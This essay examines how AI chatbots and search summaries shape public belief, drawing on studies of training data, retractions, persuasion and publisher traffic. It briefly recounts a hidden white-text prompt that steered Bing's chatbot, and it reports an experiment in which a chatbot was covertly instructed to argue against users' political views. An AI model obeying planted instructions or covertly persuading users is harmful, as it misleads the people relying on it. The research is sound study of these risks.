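# Who gains power over society as AI becomes the main reader of information

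## How does an AI read for people, and where can its reading be influenced?

An AI intermediary is a chatbot, search summary or assistant that reads sources and restates them for people in its own words. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, the AI Overview (the AI-written summary on many Google results pages) and AI Mode (Google's conversational search, which gives an answer in place of the usual list of links). Search engines used to rank pages and leave most of the reading to the user, who opened a few and drew a conclusion. An intermediary takes over that reading, so anyone who can change what it reads, or how it words what it has read, gains some influence over what people believe. That could be the company that runs the system, a government, a widely read source, a propagandist or a marketer, and how much influence each has depends a good deal on the stage at which they act.

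Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether the weed killer Roundup is safe. Experts disagree about whether its active ingredient, glyphosate, causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classes glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but Bayer, which bought Roundup's maker Monsanto, says regulators worldwide consider it safe when used as directed.

One of the most cited papers on Roundup's safety is a review from 2000, signed by three scientists outside Monsanto, which concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". In 2017 a lawsuit brought out an internal email in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. The journal retracted the review in November 2025, when it had 614 citations,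 according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The retraction is disputed. Bayer holds that the acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's part, and the toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call for the journal to reverse the retraction in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*.

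We can trace how the text reaches the person with the lawn without settling the toxicology. The model may have learned from the text before release, or the system may look it up after the person asks a question.

### From the web page to the model

Both routes start with a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages for a search index, a web archive or AI training. A site can use a file named robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts to leave alone. The RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard for this file, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler can ignore them.

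OpenAI runs one crawler for training and another for search, and lets a site refuse either without refusing the other. It also has an agent that opens a page because a user's question calls for it, and there, the company notes, robots.txt may not apply. (Until December 2025 OpenAI's documentation listed that agent among those the file governed, as the trade site PPC Land reported.)

But a publisher that blocks crawlers controls only its own copy. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the researchers who asked the journal for the retraction, found that documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited the Roundup review without caveat even after 2017. They also found the review in Wikipedia. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), they report that several volunteers tried to add a note there about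 who wrote the paper, but higher-level editors kept the notes out. Many models' training data, the text they learn from before release, includes Wikipedia. So a few volunteer editors, or whoever maintains a health agency's website, can affect what a chatbot later repeats about glyphosate without dealing with an AI company.

AI companies also get much of their text second-hand. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, reports that the archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, which one of the project's engineers told Baack is still a very small part of the web. The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The Mozilla study concluded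 that generative AI in its current form would probably not exist without the archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that most of Common Crawl's money comes from the family foundation of its founder, the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have also donated.

Common Crawl cannot easily delete pages it has collected. Its director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation stores pages in files that it cannot edit after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools, but it keeps the old files. Skrenta was responding to an investigation by The Atlantic, which, according to PPC Land's summary, found that Common Crawl gave AI developers millions of paywalled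 news articles to train on. He denies that the crawler goes behind paywalls and says that donors have no influence over what the archive collects or removes.

Even if he is right about the donors, the archive still has influence, because it takes in whatever its crawler reaches, including propaganda, and every company that downloads a copy inherits that selection. CNN, NBC and USA Today joined a group of 20 publishers who opted out, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Opting out also changes the selection, because future models that draw on the archive will learn less from these publishers. Common Crawl is not the only supplier that publishers complain about. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, which runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to AI makers as training data, according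 to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

In training, the company runs this text through the model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts such text well. The model does not store a separate copy of each page that someone could later remove, and it often misses corrections. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 papers that had drawn wide attention and that journals had retracted before October 2023. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it. All three models had training data that ran at least nine months past the last retraction, but the best recognised 29 of the 161 and the worst 19. They often replied that the abstract gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall raises the possibility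 that the models had learned of more retractions than they connected with the question, but a user would still get the wrong answer.

If the company later tries to remove a claim from its model, the model may still be able to answer other questions about it. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used one set of questions to train two small open models to forget claims from retracted papers, then tested them with a second set that asked about the same claims in other forms. One of the models, OLMo, originally answered 88% of the first set and 85% of the second exactly right. After one common method of unlearning, it answered 45% of the first set correctly but still 78% of the second.

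Results varied with the method and the model. In one run Llama, the other model, lost most of both sets of claims, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65 to 51, so it lost much other knowledge too. Commercial models are far larger than these two, so the results may not apply to them. For now the reliable remedy is to leave the text out of the next model's training data. For the Roundup review, that would also mean finding its conclusion in the hundreds of papers that cite it.

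The company then tunes the model by training it further on selected examples to shape how it answers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in 2024, it said the feature used a version of GPT-4o tuned for search, partly on text generated by other models. Tuning could teach a model, for example, to report a dispute between agencies or to prefer one kind of authority. Outsiders have no direct access to this step, so a government that wants a different answer has to use law or pressure to get the company to change the model. Any change lasts until the company tunes the model again or replaces it.

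### From the question to the answer

All of this happens before the person with the lawn types a question. The next stage is retrieval, in which the system fetches pages for the model to use in its answer. ChatGPT may search on its own if the question seems to need current information, and users can also ask it to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites the question into narrower queries when it uses outside search providers, and it may add the user's rough location or details stored from earlier chats. OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as a provider for customers in companies and universities, so a change at Bing can alter what ChatGPT finds without any decision by OpenAI.

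The way an AI system rewrites a question into search queries can steer the answer before the system retrieves any pages. Google calls its version query fan-out and gives the example of someone asking how to fix a weedy lawn. The system might search for both "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". If it searched only for the first, the answer would probably be advice on which product to buy.

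Each query then runs against an index, a stored catalogue of pages, and a ranking system puts the matches in order. Google uses its ordinary search index and core ranking systems for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a page that ranks well in ordinary search has an advantage in the AI features too. Publishers and outsiders can try to influence this stage without anyone's permission. The Schneier on Security essay *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* recounts how the computer scientist Mark Riedl put a note on his website, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's chatbot soon described him that way, but later stopped.

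Companies can also reverse decisions quickly at this stage. ChatGPT search takes about a day to adjust when a site changes its robots.txt file, and an operator can remove a bad site from its own results at once. In 2025 MIT Technology Review asked four AI tools for academic research questions based on 21 retracted papers, in a test that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Consensus referred to 18 of the papers and Elicit to five, and none of the four tools noted a retraction. Consensus has since added retraction records to its search engine, a fix that requires no retraining. The blogger aarontay writes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant leave out retracted papers altogether, and suspects that some rivals merely push them far down the ranking.

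An operator can block a bad page from retrieval within hours, but if a model was trained on that page, the effect may last as long as the model does. Even in retrieval, blocking the page is only a partial fix, because the AI can still find the same claim wherever else it appears.

A block also has no effect when the system answers without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs recorded no website visits for 15.6% of all the answers and 34% of those from Google's Gemini models.

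In the last step, the model turns the pages into a few paragraphs, which determines which findings are included, how much doubt is kept and which pages are linked. In the same data, Perplexity's Sonar models typically drew on ten relevant pages and cited five, while 92% of Gemini's answers had no clickable citation. Those models are now old, and the answers came through programming interfaces instead of the ordinary apps, so today's rates may be quite different. The logs from OpenAI's models matched the citations almost perfectly. Strauss and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trimmed the logs to the pages it cited. If so, outsiders cannot count the pages a model read but didn't cite, and newer models would not solve this problem by themselves.

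### Three tests of power

Riedl changed only an answer about himself, and only for a short time. Three tests help distinguish that kind of influence from power over a society: how many people an actor affects (reach), whether the actor can change the result at will (discretion), and whether people or publishers who dislike the result have no alternative (lack of exit).

A newspaper editor has wide discretion and can drop a story an hour before printing. But the editor's decisions reach only the paper's readers, who can buy another paper, and a rejected writer can try another editor. This is gatekeeping in its older sense, in which publishers filter what writers offer them and amplify what they choose.

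A search engine that ranks links has far greater reach. The company has discretion over the ranking but exercises it indirectly, by adjusting a formula, and the pages keep their own words. A reader who distrusts the top result can open the fifth, but a website that depends on search traffic cannot easily do without the dominant engine.

An AI intermediary controls wording as an editor does, but its reach is closer to a search engine's. *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency* (Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey, 2025) describes the change as a single verdict replacing a visible marketplace of links. Newspapers also gave readers one wording and hid what they cut, and few people ever read far down a page of search results, but the list at least showed that other sources existed. A person who reads one paragraph on Roundup may never learn that a cancer agency and a set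 of regulators disagreed about it.

An AI system's operator can block a site today or retune the model next month, but it may be unable to remove a particular claim the model has learned. Users can switch to a rival chatbot in a minute, but the rival may have learned from the same archive or use the same search provider.

Errors are also harder to correct. When Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal about the Roundup review, an editor investigated within a month, and the journal later published a notice of more than a thousand words. Pattison and colleagues argue that there is no ready way to correct a false statement in an AI Overview, because the error may have a complicated origin that the links beside it do not show.

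## How many people learn through AI, and how far does it change their beliefs?

An AI intermediary can sway a society only if many people get information from it and some of them change their minds as a result. Surveys now estimate how many people use these systems for news, and several large experiments have measured how much the answers change people's opinions.

### Who gets news from AI

For the 2026 edition of its annual Digital News Report, the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Ten per cent had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

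By comparison, 54% got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Adding chatbot users to the social media and video figure raises it only to 56%, so most people who get news from a chatbot also get it from those platforms, and a slanted chatbot answer is only one influence on what they believe.

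Use of chatbots for news varies widely by age and country. Among the youngest respondents, 17% used them for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), a podcast on the findings, the report's co-author Amy Ross Arguedas gives figures of 14% for South Korea and 4% for the UK, the lowest of any country surveyed. She says use barely grew in the United States and grew most where people already got much of their news through social and video networks.

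People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow it more closely than most. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day. Use was also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Ross Arguedas attributes this to the effort of opening a chatbot and typing something. These people probably hold firmer views than average, which should make them harder to persuade.

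Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, but the figure was 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try one, so this gap doesn't show that using a chatbot builds trust.

In the institute's survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, which suggests that a little under half of these users regularly click through. Reports disagree about how often users check the sources, mostly because of the 4% figure. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* sets it beside the 44% of users who trust AI news, as though both figures were shares of users.

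Even that figure may be too high, since people often misremember what they do online or give the answer that sounds responsible. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though this isn't limited to news. So a large share of users see only the chatbot's wording.

### The larger audience in search

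The institute's 10% covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini but not AI answers inside search engines, which are the AI that most people encounter. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. People see Overviews without having to choose them or trust them beforehand, and some may not realise that AI wrote them.

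But that figure includes anyone who saw an Overview about a football score. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026, and Google returned an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government. The Reuters Institute likewise notes that Google shows a row of press articles instead of an Overview when people search for breaking news, although searches for the background to a story can still bring up an Overview.

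The form of the search matters more than the topic. Overviews appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types the name of a senator will usually get links. Someone who asks whether Roundup is safe will more likely get a paragraph from Google, since 56% of searches that began with "is" produced one. (About half of the trending searches concerned sport, so the overall rate says little about what an ordinary person sees in a week.)

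General chatbot use has also grown much faster than use for news. The institute found that the share of people using generative AI weekly across six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. Most of these conversations have little to do with politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

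AI is not yet the main reader of the news, and in some rich countries it is far from it. People use it much more for questions about their health, money or lawn. These questions can also be political, as the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows, but few people who ask them think of themselves as following the news.

### How often the answers are wrong

The largest audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

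A single AI answer can combine several problems. When Radio France asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a comedy segment as if it were reporting, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the material.

The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says in its headline that assistants do so 45% of the time. That overstates the result, because the 45% includes answers that had correct facts but no usable link. Gemini also raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with about a third for each of the other assistants. The broadcasters had told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do and which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The graders also worked for organisations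 that compete with AI companies for an audience.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first round of tests to 37% in the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), but the models have changed a great deal since the test.

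More recent audits still find errors. The evaluator Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive topics. The chatbots did worse when a policy had recently changed or when a rule applied in only one part of the UK.

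Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used a language model to split 7,491 of Google's Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, the pages did not mention the point, and for 4.1% they contradicted it or one another. One Overview, for example, described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a flyby.

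The automatic checking seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. In both errors, the model had overstated how well the cited pages supported the Overview. But the team could not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which Overviews often cite, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there. A claim can also be true even if the cited pages don't support it.

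The figures of one in nine claims and 45% of answers are compatible because an Overview in this sample contained about 13 claims. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, nearly four in five Overviews would contain at least one. They probably cluster in the worse answers, so the real share should be lower.

AI systems do better when they are given a single article and don't have to find, choose or combine sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of individual articles from 15 US outlets across the political spectrum, produced by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. The summaries were broadly accurate and reduced political bias. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots handled it better than the reporters testing them had expected, though the AI summaries above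 search results did worse.

Errors alone give nobody much power. If a chatbot wrongly favours one party on Monday and its rival on Tuesday, the public is worse informed but neither party gains. None of these error rates shows how many of the mistakes favour the same side. Influence over a society depends more on how far people would change their beliefs if someone deliberately biased the answers.

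### How far a conversation can move someone

The largest effects come from conversations in which an AI system is used to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

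The AI systems moved people about 14 points on average towards the assigned position. Ordinary online workers moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours each. Some returned after a day's practice against the AI that had beaten them and reached 9.7 points.

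The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

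In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7p more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, a seventh of the original, which is still notable so long after a single chat. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

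Votes for well-known candidates are also harder to shift than views on policy. Before the 2024 US presidential election, researchers had voters chat for about six minutes with a bot that favoured Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the same approach moved people about 10 points.

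### What happens in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers had picked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla wanted to know what would happen if a company quietly told its chatbot to push a political view while people used it as they normally would.

The researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot for another eight weeks. A second group got a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which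 a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated one survey item, a basic income of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

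The 21 points count people who would switch sides in a vote, and many people are close to switching, so the figure can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. Velez and colleagues also report that people moved an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Stretched to a scale of 100, that is about 12 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain on other issues, so the two teams agree on how persuasive an open conversation is. The American experiment also shows that such conversations seldom happen.

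The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income and brought it up in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked the topic because it connects with jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw an argument.

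The argument's rarity explains only part of the gap, because even people who encountered it shifted their views by an estimated one-fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. A passing mention contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it few, but their views shifted no more.

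Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the survey straight after it, while some in the covert group had last read an argument weeks before. Among people for whom there had been an opportunity to present a covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was about three times as large as in the whole covert group. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, but it is consistent with the fading of persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues saw.

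The covert group rated its chatbot as somewhat more biased than the group with only the ordinary chatbot did, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though it used the chatbot just as much during the study. Suspicion can also weaken the effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a model was less persuasive when people were warned before the chat that its training data might make it lean left or right. A company that pushes its views harder therefore risks losing both users and influence.

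Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on heated issues. They also point out that a determined company could go beyond a cautious instruction and train the model to persuade, and that slanted sources might have larger effects than the instruction they used did.

### When the slant is in the answer itself

The covert chatbot had to steer conversations about other topics towards basic income. A chatbot that gives a slanted answer to a question about Roundup doesn't have to change the subject, and the one experiment close to this situation found a much larger effect.

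Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had an AI summary stressing the benefits, some had one stressing the harms, and some had none. People who saw a summary moved towards its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much opinions vary. On the same kind of measure, the effect was 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income and 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert argument.

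So a short summary that nobody argued with had an effect closer to that of an open attempt to persuade. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differ, but it suggests that the covert chatbot did badly largely because it had to raise a topic the user hadn't asked about.

The summaries that stressed harms also made people less supportive of related policies and less willing to act, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. This may matter for a case like glyphosate, where a summary could start with the cancer agency's view or the regulators' view. A summary that stressed harms changed attitudes more when it was at the top of the page than in the middle, and Google puts its Overviews at the top. People who trusted AI more also tended to change their attitudes more.

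The effect is probably smaller in practice. The study compared slanted summaries with a page that had no summary, so part of the effect may come from having any summary at all. Ordinary Overviews also often mention both sides. Real searchers may read other pages afterwards, or search again next month and get a different answer.

### From one person to a whole country

A simple multiplication turns effects on individuals into a rough effect on public opinion:

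average shift = share of people reached × share of them who meet the altered answer × shift per person

Each week, 10% of survey respondents use chatbots for news. If a slanted chatbot reached the same share of a country, and all of them saw slanted answers that moved them by 1 point, average opinion would shift by 0.1 point. If the answers moved them by 21 points, the average would shift by 2.1 points. The table also includes two cases in which the open conversation shifts average opinion less, either because fewer people have it or because its effect fades to a seventh of its original size, as it did in Britain.

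| Case | Share reached | Share of those who meet the slant | Shift per person | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 10% | all | 1 point | 0.1 point |
| One open conversation | 10% | all | 21 points | 2.1 points |
| One open conversation, but only a tenth of users have it | 10% | 10% | 21 points | 0.2 point |
| One open conversation, months later | 10% | all | 3 points | 0.3 point |

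In a yes-or-no vote, each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. A shift of 2.1 points would therefore change the margin by 4.2 points, which would decide many elections, while a shift of 0.1 point would decide very few.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 1-point effect might be zero, and it already averages in people who never saw an argument, so the first row doesn't adjust for them again. The 21 points come from one issue on which few Americans have fixed views, and from paid participants who had agreed to talk. No company could get every user into such a conversation without being noticed. People who use chatbots for news are also more politically engaged than the public, so effects measured on other groups may not apply to them.

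The first number in the multiplication could also be far too low, because Overviews reach many more people than chatbots do. A slanted answer to a common health question would reach everyone who asked it. Suppose half of a country uses Google, a tenth of those people ask the question in a given year, and the answer moves each of them by 5 points. The average shift across the country is then 0.25 points. All three inputs are invented, but the example shows that a modest effect in search could shift average beliefs more than a strong effect in a chatbot.

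The multiplication also assumes that everyone is pushed in the same direction. If four chatbots have equal numbers of users, and two move their users 1 point to the left while the other two move theirs 1 point to the right, the average stays the same even though every user has moved. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model's overall political leaning can differ from its leaning on a particular topic, so even a single model may push someone in different directions on different topics.

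The basic income experiment was designed so that the chatbot argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. The 1 point change measures movement in whichever direction the chatbot argued, so much of it would cancel out across the whole group. A company that wanted the policy to pass would give everyone the same argument in favor, including people who already agreed and could not become much more supportive.

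Chatbots' slants can do harm even if they cancel out on average. If people choose chatbots that share their views, each person may move further towards the side they already favoured, which would make the country more divided without changing its average opinion.

A slant shared by most of the AI answers people read is more dangerous because nothing offsets it. It could come from a single company with most of the users, or from an archive or search provider that several companies share. Hackenburg and colleagues describe another possible source, the company that builds a persuasive model. If both sides of a campaign can use the same model, their efforts may roughly balance, but the company can still decide which positions the model will argue for.

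## What do AI companies gain over publishers, and can regulators limit it?

Google already has most of the users in search. When it answers a question on its results page, people have less reason to open the pages the answer draws on, so Google keeps attention that publishers used to get. For two decades, publishers have let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors in return. Publishers could show those visitors advertisements, sell them subscriptions and learn what they liked to read. When publishers lose visitors, they lose influence as well as income, because someone who never opens a page sees only Google's wording of it.

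### How many clicks an Overview takes away

Most early estimates came from comparing traffic before and after Google introduced AI Overviews, or searches with an Overview and searches without one. In both cases, something else might have caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by choosing at random who would see Overviews.

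The two researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that first checked their browsing history, to screen out people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys, and then recorded their searches and clicks. The study included 1,065 people, each for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

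The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The first two groups give the cleanest comparison, because over 95% of the people in them either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

Google produced an Overview, or would have produced one, for about 41% of these two groups' searches. On those searches, the Overview cut clicks on unpaid links to other websites by about 40%, to an average of 0.37 among people who saw it, compared with 0.62 among people who didn't, according to PPC Land's account of the paper's June revision. It also raised the share of zero-click searches, after which the user opens no outside website, from 54% to 73%. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so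 it's unlikely that they differed in some other way.

The 41% is a better guide to everyday use than the 13.7% that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found for trending searches, because it covers whatever people happened to look up. Because only 41% of searches showed an Overview, the loss across all searches was smaller than 39.8%. Each Overview reduced clicks to websites by about 0.25, or roughly 0.10 per search when averaged across all searches. People with ordinary Google made 0.53 clicks per search, so without Overviews they would have made about 0.63. By that estimate, Overviews took about a sixth of all unpaid clicks. Google can increase that share by showing Overviews more often.

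Figures for the whole market are consistent with the experiment. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60% in 2024. In the experiment, Overviews raised the zero-click rate by 19 percentage points on 41% of searches, or about 8 points overall. The close match is partly coincidental, because SparkToro also counts clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, and Google had already launched Overviews in 2024.

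Almost all the lost clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Removing one from the top raised clicks by 88%, while removing one lower down made no measurable difference. In the April draft, clicks on the first ordinary result rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search when the extension removed an Overview above it. However, Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower for questions where people would click anyway.

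People did not search more often when they had Overviews, and they clicked on just as many advertisements. So the sites that supplied the information lost visitors, while the measure closest to Google's own income stayed the same. (People clicked on advertisements so rarely that the experiment could have missed a small change.)

Users didn't report any benefit either. After two weeks, both groups gave Google about the same scores for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. These scores are weaker evidence than the clicks, because a five-point scale would not show whether someone had saved a few seconds or left with a wrong answer. Still, they make it harder to argue that publishers' losses come with a large gain for readers.

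People in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for those with ordinary Google, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory. They suspect the average person liked AI Mode even less than the survey ratings indicate, because those who disliked it most had probably left.

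All the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers. The loss of clicks could be larger on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen, but the experiment didn't test this. The 39.8% covers clicks to every kind of website, including shops and reference sites, and the researchers did not measure revenue, so it is not an estimate of what newspapers have lost.

### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

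Google replies that publishers get fewer clicks but better ones. Liz Reid, who runs its search products, has called them "higher-quality clicks", from people who are more ready to buy and stay longer. If Overviews mainly satisfy people who would have glanced at a page and left, the clicks publishers lose are worth less to them than the ones they keep.

Agarwal and Sen tested this by following people onto the websites they opened. They recorded whether people went back to the search results, whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed on the page. If Overviews filtered out careless visitors, the remaining visitors should have looked more engaged. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups on any of these measures.

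The test does not settle the whole claim, because the researchers didn't record purchases, and someone can buy a lawnmower or a subscription after a short visit. But with 0.37 clicks in place of 0.62, each remaining click would have to be worth 68% more for a website to break even.

Google has also criticised earlier studies. It said that a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that people clicked about half as often when a summary appeared, used flawed methods and a skewed set of searches. Some scepticism of earlier studies was reasonable. The marketing firm Seer Interactive found that, on searches with Overviews, the rate of unpaid clicks fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, but the rate of clicks on advertisements fell by 68%. The experiment found no change in advertisement clicks, which suggests that Seer's comparison over time picked up something besides Overviews.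 The experiment avoided this problem by using random assignment, and it still found a large loss of unpaid clicks.

### Why a publisher cannot easily refuse

A publisher that dislikes this exchange can block Googlebot, Google's main crawler, to keep its pages out of AI Overviews, but it then loses its ordinary search links too. Google uses Googlebot to collect pages for both ordinary search and the AI features inside it.

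Google offers a setting called Google-Extended that lets sites block the use of their pages in products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. But Google announced no way to refuse only AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, until June 2026. Before then, publishers had to accept the AI features or leave the search engine that supplied many of their readers. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google in September 2025 over what it calls a "forced choice", alleging that Google coerces publishers into supplying its AI.

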